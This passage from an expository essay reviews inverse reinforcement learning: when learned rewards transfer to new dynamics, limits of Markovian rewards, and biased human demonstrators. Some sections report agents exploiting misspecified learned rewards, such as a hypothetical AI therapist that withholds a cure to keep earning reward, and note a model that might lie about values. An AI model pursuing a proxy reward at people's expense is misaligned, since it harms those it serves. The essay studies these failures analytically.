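P is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely in each row. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of zero while all the others stay close to 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. They check this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states and extend the proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm, not from AIRL's design. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from fresh behaviour, and training the new policy with one that reuses past behaviour.

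The rank condition is not sufficient, though, because the two-state environment satisfies it and the reversed reward still fits the data. Both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1, which is |S| − 1. The condition falls short because P averages over the expert's actions, whereas the data can only fix the reward if *different* actions lead to different states. The random-matrix result may well hold for most large environments, but it doesn't show that rewards learned in them will transfer. The advice about training algorithms is a separate matter that experiments can test directly.

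### Watching the same expert in two environments

The assumption that rewards depend only on state is a strong one, as the missing action penalties in half-cheetah showed. An observer who also sees the expert in a second environment does not need this assumption.

Return to the two exits, and suppose that a noisy expert with temperature 1 demonstrates in both layouts. The odds with which it chooses Left over Right then reveal the difference in total reward between them. Let the unknown rewards be L and R for the two actions and G and D for the two destinations. The original layout gives

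(L + G) − (R + D) = 1,

and the swapped layout gives

(L + D) − (R + G) = −1.

Adding the equations gives L = R, and subtracting them gives G − D = 1. The observer learns, without assuming it in advance, that the expert cares about the destination and not the turn. Similarly, someone who watched the commuter both before and during the roadworks could tell whether the commuter wanted short trips or liked motorways.

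Rolland, Viano and colleagues generalised this in 2022, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two experts share one reward but act under different dynamics, P⁰ and P¹. In each environment the reward is known up to shaping, which leaves |S| free numbers. The true reward has to lie in both families of candidates, so the question is how much the two families overlap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the condition as

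rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1,

where E turns a function of states into a function of states and actions by repeating each state's value for every action. The two blocks have 2|S| columns in total. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that they have exactly one direction in common, namely adding a constant everywhere. If the condition holds, two experts are enough to determine the reward up to that constant, and the result will transfer to any dynamics.

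But this requires perfect knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can be badly misleading when an observer has only a finite set of demonstrations. Their first environment is the two-state one above, in which actions make no difference. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the experts in both environments behave almost exactly as they would if they disliked state 1, so an observer with limited data could easily infer the reversed reward. In a third environment, where the agent's actions control which state it ends up in, a policy trained on the reversed reward earns about 4.81 less than the best policy, out of a maximum possible total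 of 10.

A yes-or-no condition is therefore too coarse, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. The shaping terms that an environment permits form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. All such subspaces share the constant direction. The *second principal angle* θ between two of them measures how far they diverge in the next closest direction. When θ is very small, two rewards can be far apart and still nearly fit both sets of demonstrations, just as two lines that cross at a shallow angle stay close for a long way.

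Suppose both experts come within ε̂ of the optimum when judged by the inferred reward. The policy trained on that reward then comes within

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

of the true optimum under *any* dynamics with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the expert's randomness. This is a bound on the loss defined earlier, so it supports the absolute conclusion and not just the comparative one.

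The constants are enormous, however. For the standard noisy expert, the factor that multiplies ε̂ includes

|A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/τ),

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward and H = 1/(1 − γ). With four actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and τ = 1, these two terms alone come to about 8 × 10¹⁵. No realistic set of demonstrations could make ε̂ small enough to compensate. The factor also grows as the expert becomes more consistent, because an expert who hardly ever makes a mistake provides little evidence of what mistakes cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and might be improved. A different form of randomness already removes the exponential terms.

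Simulations by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that typical cases are much more favorable. Two experts crossed a grid in which wind sometimes pushed them off course, northward for one and eastward for the other. Each provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested the inferred reward with a southerly wind and, separately, with no wind but rotated movement controls. Stronger winds during the demonstrations made the experts' environments differ more and increased the angle, and transfer improved in both tests.

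### One environment and a small change

With a single environment and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer is impossible even to nearby dynamics. Approximate transfer is possible, though. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert under P⁰ loses at most

ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θₘₐₓ}

under new dynamics P. Here θₘₐₓ is the largest principal angle between the two environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The first term shrinks as the demonstrations improve. The second depends only on the size of the change, so no amount of extra data from the old environment will reduce it.

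Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seem to prove the opposite. They consider the standard behaviour models, both optimal and noisy, and assume that the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly. If the new dynamics differ even slightly from the old, the demonstrations cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the correct optimal policy. Some pair of rewards that fit the behaviour equally well will be the maximum distance apart in the new environment, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

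This happens because their rewards can depend on the next state and can be as large as you like. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the expert behaves as though it were worth 1. Both outcomes might be worth 1, or A might be worth 1,000,001 and B −999,999, which also average to 1 and would lead to the same behaviour. If the probability of A then rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the action is still worth 1 in the first case but is worth 2,001 in the second. Skalse and Abate call this ambiguity *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between next states while preserving the average.

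The two results are compatible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rewards depend only on states and actions, and their bound contains D, which becomes infinite if rewards are unbounded. A guarantee for small changes therefore requires prior knowledge that rules out extreme rewards. It is unclear whether we have that knowledge about people. A driver who calmly takes a familiar risk may be indifferent to the possible outcomes, or may have strong preferences about them that happen to offset each other.

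Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor. If the expert discounts at γ₁ and the new agent at γ₂, a shaping term that does not change the expert's best policy leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step for the new agent. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a small difference between the discount factors can change the new agent's best policy, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

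These results about guarantees show that some reward fitting the data will fail, but not that a typical IRL method will choose it.

### Picking one of the rewards that remain

When demonstrations fit several rewards, a method still has to choose one to act on. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli compare the options in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Many existing methods use an arbitrary compatible reward. Others optimise for the worst compatible reward, which can make them too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over all the compatible rewards within a bounded set. They avoid the obvious set, in which every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, because it makes some expert policies more probable than others.

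They prove that minimising this average loss amounts to planning with the average reward, and they derive simple formulas for that reward. For an optimal expert, the average reward is 1 for each action the expert took in a state it visited and 0 for every other action in that state. For a noisy expert, it is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

With the two exits, the average reward is 1 for Left and 0 for Right. After the swap, the agent goes Left and earns nothing. Lazzati and Metelli found similar behaviour on a ten-by-ten grid when they reversed the direction controls in the new environment. Their agent largely replayed the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to mimic the expert as closely as the new dynamics allowed. Giving every explanation of the behaviour equal weight is reasonable under complete ignorance, but the possible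 goals cancel out and only the actions remain. This shows how little one environment reveals about the expert's goal.

Another approach settles the ambiguity by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, fixes the reward of a reference action in every state and then studies how errors in the inferred reward affect the new policy. The usual procedure estimates the reward first and then plugs it into the new problem. The paper's *coupled* method solves both problems together. This removes one important way that errors in fitting the old environment carry over to the new one, though errors in estimating the old dynamics still carry over.

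One test of coupling used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, with "no treatment" as the reference action. With few expert demonstrations, coupling reduced the mean squared error in the estimated value of patient states from 83.38 to 6.74. The treatment policy improved much less, and its shortfall from the optimum fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

Coupling makes better use of the reward that the convention selects, but it cannot correct a bad convention. In the two-exit problem, if the convention assigns zero to Right in S and to the only available action in each of G and D, then Left must receive the full point of reward. The learned reward then fails after the swap, even with perfect data. The paper explicitly takes the choice of convention as given and does not try to resolve the ambiguity.

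### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Unlike averages and conventions, more environments provide new evidence. Because demonstrations are expensive, an engineer's choice of environments matters. In 2024, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed that the learner design environments in which its current reward estimate is likely to do badly. The method worked well in their experiments but came without guarantees. Villin and colleagues later provided guarantees for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments.

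The method starts with a warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right. The learner then calculates, for each environment, how strongly the best policy there depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where that dependence is strongest, updates its estimate and repeats. It therefore requests few demonstrations in environments that would only confirm its current estimate.

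After n demonstrations, the worst loss across the listed environments is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Twice as many demonstrations roughly halve the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The learner knows the relevant features of every state and action.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights of limited size.
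- The expert is optimal for that reward except for noise, and the learner knows the temperature of the noise.
- The reward stays the same in every environment.

If the expert is slightly suboptimal or the learner assumes the wrong temperature, the bound gains an extra error term proportional to the expert's shortfall.

For environments not on the list, the bound has two parts. One shrinks like 1/n, as before. The other is a bias from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but did not influence behaviour in any of the listed ones, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. For example, if bollards keep cars out of the precinct in every listed environment, we would learn nothing about the commuter's concern for pedestrians from a thousand more mornings of driving.

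Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. The table shows the worst loss (lower is better) over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training environments, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

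| What the learner did | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred a reward, choosing environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Inferred a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned the expert's behaviour in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
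| Imitated experts from several environments with one policy (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The reward inferred from a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns, which counts against the comparative conclusion as a general claim. The features gave each state-action pair its own weight, so the learner could store the old dynamics in the reward, as happened with AIRL's state-action reward. Optimising such a reward can do more damage than copying the expert's actions. When the training environments were equivalent, meaning they all revealed the same information about the reward, imitation did about as well as reward learning.

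The headline result, up to five times fewer demonstrations, comes from another test with 100 small mazes, each with randomly placed walls and three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what a learner that took the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The faster learner skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. A version that used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up caught up after about 60.

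The fast learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The simulated expert then wandered at random, and the learner correctly inferred that all the reachable squares were equally good. This inference is sound when the expert's randomness follows a known formula. But a person in an unsolvable maze might search methodically, get annoyed or sit down, and a learner using that formula would wrongly treat any of these as evidence about which squares the person likes.

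### Which guarantees would carry over to people

Theorems are more valuable for learning human values than for robotics because, if their assumptions held for people, they would bound a loss that no one can measure directly.

The state-only guarantee would be the most convenient because it needs just one environment and covers any change in the dynamics. It would apply only if people cared solely about the states they end up in, not about what they do or how they got there. Their actions would also need to influence the environment enough to reveal those preferences. If people do care about actions, a learner restricted to state-only rewards will attribute that concern to something else, and the guarantee will not hold.

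The guarantee for small changes has weaker requirements. Values can depend on actions, and a single environment is enough, provided that the values have known limits and people are noisily optimal. The permitted loss grows with the size of the change, so the guarantee would be stronger for a new bus lane than for a new form of government.

The guarantees from several environments come closest to what learning portable values would require. Human life supplies the necessary variety, since people move house, change jobs and live through shortages and new laws. An observer who knew the dynamics in each setting could use a record of people's behavior much as Villin and colleagues' learner uses its list. But the reward has to stay constant across settings, so records of many people would help only if those people shared the same values, and records of one person over many years only if that person's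 values had not changed. Observers of history also can't choose the most informative environment to observe next, so they would lose the efficiency of active selection, but sufficiently different environments could still determine a reward.

Even then, "any dynamics" covers only changes in how the same actions move an agent between the same states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem assigns no value to a state that was missing from the old environments. Villin and colleagues' features could in principle extend a reward to new situations, since a weight learned for travel time applies to any trip. This works if the list of features contains everything that will matter and past circumstances varied enough to reveal each weight.

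## How control rewards differ from human values

The argument's second premise is that human values are enough like the rewards in the transfer experiments. Those rewards are short. For half-cheetah, the documentation page Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* defines the reward at each step as

forward speed − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²),

where a₁ to a₆ are the torques at the six joints, each between −1 and 1. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second with every joint at half strength earns 5 − 0.15 = 4.85. A variant for research on competing objectives, MO-Gymnasium's *mo-halfcheetah*, reports speed and effort separately, and the weights 1.0 and 0.1 recover the original reward. Two numbers therefore describe everything the demonstrator wants.

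The learner also receives the right ingredients. Forward speed is one of the 17 measurements that make up the cheetah's observation, and the torques are the action itself. McKinney and colleagues call the reward "essentially" linear in the observation, the action and the next observation. (The effort term squares the torques, so it is not quite linear.)

Human values differ from this reward in at least four ways. People care about far more than two things, and nobody can give the learner a complete list of them. People also care about how an outcome came about. Finally, nobody can look up the true reward to check what the learner has inferred.

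The number of things people care about is probably the least serious of these differences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists fast cars, freedom of speech, national holidays and the preservation of the tiger among the things people value. But Villin and colleagues' learner already handled 100 separate weights, and learning a longer list is the same kind of problem with more demonstrations required.

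Learning a person's values is harder when the learner doesn't know which states the person distinguishes. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), contrasts chess with most of life. In chess, anyone can write down the reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Elsewhere, a person may track things that the learner's description of the state leaves out. The learner then has to discover both the person's states and how the person scores them.

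### A promise and a patrol

Suppose the commuter sometimes promises a neighbour a lift to work, which adds ten minutes to the trip. As before, the state consists of her car's position, the time and the traffic. She drives to work alone on Tuesday, when she has promised nothing, and again on Wednesday, when she has promised a lift. On both days she parks in the same space at half past eight.

A state-only reward gives the two drives the same score, because they pass through the same states. A reward that can also depend on actions does no better, because she makes the same turns. It could penalise the act of promising, but not the breaking of the promise. These invented scores show why:

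| | Drives alone | Gives the lift |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | −10 |
| Promise | −50 | −10 |

A reward that adds one score for the conversation and another for the drive cannot produce the totals in the table. Under such a reward, giving the lift would change the total by the same amount in both rows, but in the table it lowers the total by 10 in the first row and raises it by 40 in the second.

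A full enough description of the world would include the neighbour's memory of the promise, and a state-only reward could then assign different values to the two mornings. But it would be rewarding the absence of disappointed neighbours, so an agent with that reward would have no reason to keep a promise to someone who has since forgotten it or died.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give a more formal example in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. A concrete version is a guard who patrols between a north gate and a south gate, passing through a hall. The guard must go south through the hall after visiting the north gate and north after visiting the south gate, so the right action in the hall alternates. But for any reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. A guard who always turns south in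 the hall will shuttle between the hall and the south gate forever.

Such a policy breaks the rule on every visit to the hall except possibly the first, not half the time as Arnold and colleagues calculate. A policy that tosses a coin in the hall would fail half the time. A reward of zero everywhere would permit the correct patrol along with every other behavior.

Researchers call a reward *Markovian* if it depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies tasks that no such reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three broad classes of task that are difficult to express with these rewards: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk, and *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Human values plausibly include all three. For example, many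 people would rather have a certain modest income than gamble for a larger one, and many value being free to leave a place even if they never do.

If the state includes the whole history, the two mornings end in different states and the reward can score them differently. But as Arnold and colleagues point out, the agent will then never be in the same state twice, so IRL cannot generalise from one state to another. If the commuter passes 30 junctions with two options at each, a single morning has about a billion possible histories. An observer would record about 10,000 mornings in 40 working years. Without some assumption about which histories are alike, those mornings provide no information about the other histories.

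*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a useful compromise, in which rewards depend on the current step and on a small memory with a fixed number of settings. For the commuter, a memory with two settings, "lift promised" and "no lift promised", is enough to reproduce the table, and the observer can pool all the mornings on which she had promised a lift. A memory with a fixed number of settings cannot keep an open-ended tally of favours owed. A realistic memory for promises would also need more than two settings, since a promise lapses if the neighbour cancels and may not bind at all if the commuter made it under threat.

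Someone still has to decide what the memory should record. Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL cannot supply either "moral splitting", which adds just enough history, or "moral grouping", which merges histories that are morally alike. They propose writing norms in a formal logic and having the agent maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. A system could learn such norms from instruction or observation, but it would then be learning more than a reward function.

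### The right numbers from the wrong feature

Even a learned reward that fits its training data almost perfectly may depend on something irrelevant. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) studied an agent that moves around a small grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. This task was much easier than IRL because they gave the network the true rewards.

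The network's predictions closely matched the true reward. But when Michaud and colleagues measured which pixels affected the output, it depended almost entirely on the image after the move. This was surprising because the agent is hiding the goal in that image. They guessed that the network was producing 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise, and they confirmed this with hand-made images. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had just reached the first one. With many goals, the output was well below 0.

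Michaud and colleagues then built a grid with a goal in both corners and trained new policies on the learned reward. The learned reward's values were badly wrong in this grid, at about 0 on a goal and slightly less elsewhere, but the policies earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because an agent standing on one goal leaves only the other visible, so the learned reward still ranked standing on a goal above standing anywhere else.

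The learned reward's flaws would not always be harmless. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent reaches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for this object and earn no true reward. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because the learned reward had already been close to 1 for hand-made images without a goal.

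The same pattern appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen. With the display, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 712, and one trained on the true reward scored 1746. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the learned reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Inspecting the network therefore showed which changes would disturb the learned reward, but not whether they would harm the resulting behaviour.

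A researcher who has the true reward function can compare it directly with the learned one, using a measure called EPIC. But Michaud and colleagues note that people need reward learning precisely when they cannot write down the true reward, so EPIC does not help then. People can still judge individual cases, such as a grid without goals, if somebody thinks of the right case to ask about. For human values, that means anticipating the situations in which a reward based on the wrong feature would differ from one based on the right feature.

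### Means that look like ends

De Font-Reaulx discusses a different kind of wrong feature. Miriam gets vaccinated against flu because she does not want to catch it. An IRL system that observes this might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it cannot record that she values the vaccination *because* it prevents flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes a representation that can:

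V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all the outcomes x that o affects.

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is the part she values for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better she expects things to go with respect to x if o happens than if it does not.

Suppose Miriam scores catching flu at −100, and vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −4 − (−10) = 6. Next year the virus changes and the vaccine stops working, so her risk is 10% either way and the value of vaccination falls to zero. A system that inferred a fixed reward of 6 for vaccination will keep arranging injections for her, while one that inferred how much she dislikes flu will stop and can look for another way to reduce her risk.

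IRL can in principle represent the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means to something else. A reward for being healthy, combined with an accurate model of how vaccines work, leads to vaccination this year and not the next. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning already has suitable tools for modelling such relations. But this year's behaviour fits both a reward for being healthy and a reward for being vaccinated, just as a driver's choice of the motorway fits both wanting a short trip and liking motorways.

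Confusing means with ends can do harm even if the world stays the same. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state worth −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount M. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

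With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it scores the intermediate state 5, because people like to see the agent get there. Under this reward, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

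In their definition, a learned reward mixes the true reward r with the long-run value V of each state:

(1 − β)r + βV,

up to scale and an added constant. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck in this way if M is large enough and ε small enough. Shaping avoids this problem when the dynamics stay the same, because its formula takes away a state's bonus when the agent leaves. A reward that simply includes V pays the bonus again for every step the agent remains.

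Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce the mistake. Suppose people compare two short clips partly by how promising the final states look, but the learning method assumes they count only the reward within each clip. In the extreme case, with single-move clips and unlimited data, the method learns V instead of r.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from an earlier study that was trained on a learned reward and stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist keeps prompting short abstentions and never builds up to a cure. The theorem covers only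 the three-state example, but its two conditions are common in human life. Some valuable ends, such as a cure, are hard to reach repeatedly, while the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

De Font-Reaulx argues optimistically that, because values are structured, a learner that knows why people value things can predict how they would value things they have never encountered. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the health and safety that almost everyone wants. We can predict for the same reason that people would not want an unprecedented catastrophe. This is a good argument against the view that human values are a random list, because it shows that many values follow from others. But it does not show how few basic values there are, and a learner still has to identify those.

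### Features from a pretrained model

Much of the difficulty so far comes from the learner starting with no prior knowledge. It has not learned that promises matter, that a goal differs from an empty grid or that vaccines prevent disease. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing has already learned a lot about all of these. If it can supply the right features, the complexity of human values matters much less, because the demonstrations only have to show which familiar concern applies.

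*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tested this idea with robot arms. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on the table. A system that compares appearances may pick the scrubber, and one that compares words may pick the toothbrush. GIFT first gives a language model, GPT-4o, the person's demonstrations alongside trajectories the person did not prefer, and prompts it to infer an intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". GPT-4o then classifies the new objects by whether they serve that intention. GIFT treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and the other objects as distractions, and applies the original learned reward without retraining it.

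GIFT was tested on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects that were absent from training. Each method was scored on how often its reward picked the preferred of two trajectories. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, and by 20% on two harder ones, such as packing a bag. It also beat a version that used the same language model without first inferring an intention, so the demonstrations did contribute something. A physical robot arm also favoured the right objects in two of the tasks.

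The experiment still resembles half-cheetah in some ways. Amin and colleagues chose the intentions themselves and, in simulation, generated the preferred trajectories from a known reward. This reward was a weighted sum of measured features they supplied, such as the distance from the gripper to an object. The language model received objects as words rather than camera images. GIFT also cannot abstain when the intention is uncertain. It shows that a pretrained model can extend a simple reward to new objects when a short phrase captures what the person wants.

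A pretrained model could also help with promises. It can read how an outcome came about and recognise a broken promise in a story it has never encountered, which is roughly the moral grouping that Arnold and colleagues said IRL lacked. But in GIFT, the reward inferred from demonstrations stays fixed and the language model does the generalising. If this route makes human values portable, the result will owe much to what people have written and little to the transfer experiments with mazes and ants.

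### Representing values and acting on them

In the essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues more broadly that language models have eased the problem. He addresses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very difficult. On his reading, they expected two hard problems: writing down a function that judges outcomes as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI system to care about maximising it. He argues that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

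Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the hard part had always been getting human values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. Barnett answered that this missed his point, because a system might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas developers can see GPT-4's judgements and could use them as an objective.

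Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that a program could just as easily phone a random person and ask what was good, which nobody thinks would solve much of the alignment problem. Others replied that the comparison was unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it. Another commenter questioned the distinction, asking what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them.

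Barnett's argument weakens one objection to the second premise. If a model can recognise most of what people care about, nobody has to write the list of features by hand, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. However, a model that answers questions well can still be unsafe to use as an objective. McKinney and colleagues' relearners found false peaks in rewards that had worked well for the original agents, and a powerful agent could search for outcomes that a language model wrongly rates highly. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the question was whether powerful systems would do so *robustly*, including when something optimises much harder against what they have learned.

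A learned reward may also not need to capture everything people value. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on a system's motivation to reject options for "rogue behavior", rather than on whether it wants the same long-term outcomes as people. Instilling that motivation is a much narrower goal than learning portable human values. But the motivation applies to actions, so the state-only rewards that transferred best in the maze and ant experiments are poorly suited to expressing it.

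## Demonstrators who make mistakes

The argument's third premise is that people demonstrate their values well enough for a learner to infer them. The transfer experiments could not test this because their demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward. These programs pursued the reward competently, and the learning methods assumed that they would. People, however, forget appointments, misjudge risks and put off work they care about, and many of these mistakes follow a pattern.

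Most IRL methods rely on one of three behaviour models. The *optimal* model assumes that a person always takes one of the best available actions. The *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model describes the noisy expert of the transfer theorems, who makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. The *maximal causal entropy* model assumes that a person balances reward against keeping her choices varied. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human data differ observably from the data these models produce.

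### The road she has never heard of

A commuter drives to work on a highway that takes 30 minutes. It is the fastest route she knows, but a back road would take only 25. Suppose a learner uses the optimal model, with a reward of minus one per minute plus a possible bonus b for using the highway. The highway is her best choice only if

−30 + b ≥ −25,

so b must be at least 5. The learner concludes that she likes the highway enough to spend five extra minutes on it. A learner that allowed for ignorance could conclude instead that she wants a short trip and doesn't know about the back road. Both readings predict the highway every morning, so they fit the data equally well.

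Now a tunnel opens, which takes 27 minutes, and everybody hears about it. If she likes the highway that much, it still scores at least −25 against −27 for the tunnel, and she should stay where she is. If she merely wants a short trip, she will switch to the tunnel, the fastest route she now knows. (A planner that had a full map and knew she wanted a short trip would send her down the back road, which was the best route all along.)

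Allowing for noise makes the error worse. Suppose she takes the highway on 99 mornings in 100, and the learner uses the noisily rational model with a temperature of one minute. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to an advantage of ln 99, or about 4.6 minutes, so the inferred bonus rises to 9.6. Her consistency came from ignorance, but the model treats it as evidence of a strong preference. The model would predict that she uses the tunnel about once in 740 mornings.

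When she does take the tunnel, her choice contradicts the inferred reward. The learner can still keep the assumption that produced this reward, which is that she chooses optimally, by adding a second bonus of at least two minutes for tunnels.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several errors of this kind. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that doesn't work. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

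Procrastination leads to a more systematic error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet when the time comes they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Researchers model this as *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives immediate rewards extra weight, so people make plans that they later abandon.

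Steinhardt and Evans simulated the effect of procrastination on IRL. Alice has nine days to finish a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns a reward R, minus a small amount for each day of delay. A fully rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never. The simulated Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the last possible day. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1. When she finally finished, its estimate of R rose only to about its starting value, because the model attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

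More accurate prediction doesn't reliably correct such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her real goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring its score below 99%. Selecting models by predictive accuracy would then favour the one with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans accept that closer observation might reveal the goal, since people who work towards something behave differently from people who enjoy the work. But they point out that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models built on a better understanding of the mechanism.

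The available records make long-term goals even harder to infer. Internet services hold short snapshots of many people, which reveal little about any one person's plans. When a service has years of data on one user, the data mostly covers what she did online. It might show that she read course notes for months but leave out the exam and the job she was reading them for.

### Inferring the mistakes as well

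A more ambitious learner could try to infer a person's mistakes and values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all her biases. The observer knows her complete policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it is given.

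Acting cautiously does not remove the danger, because whatever policy a system follows, some reward compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. Consider five explanations of the commuter's mornings:

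| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the fastest route she knows | A short trip |
| Chooses optimally with full knowledge | To use the highway |
| Does what she does, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions she takes |
| Takes the route that looks worst for her aims | A long trip |

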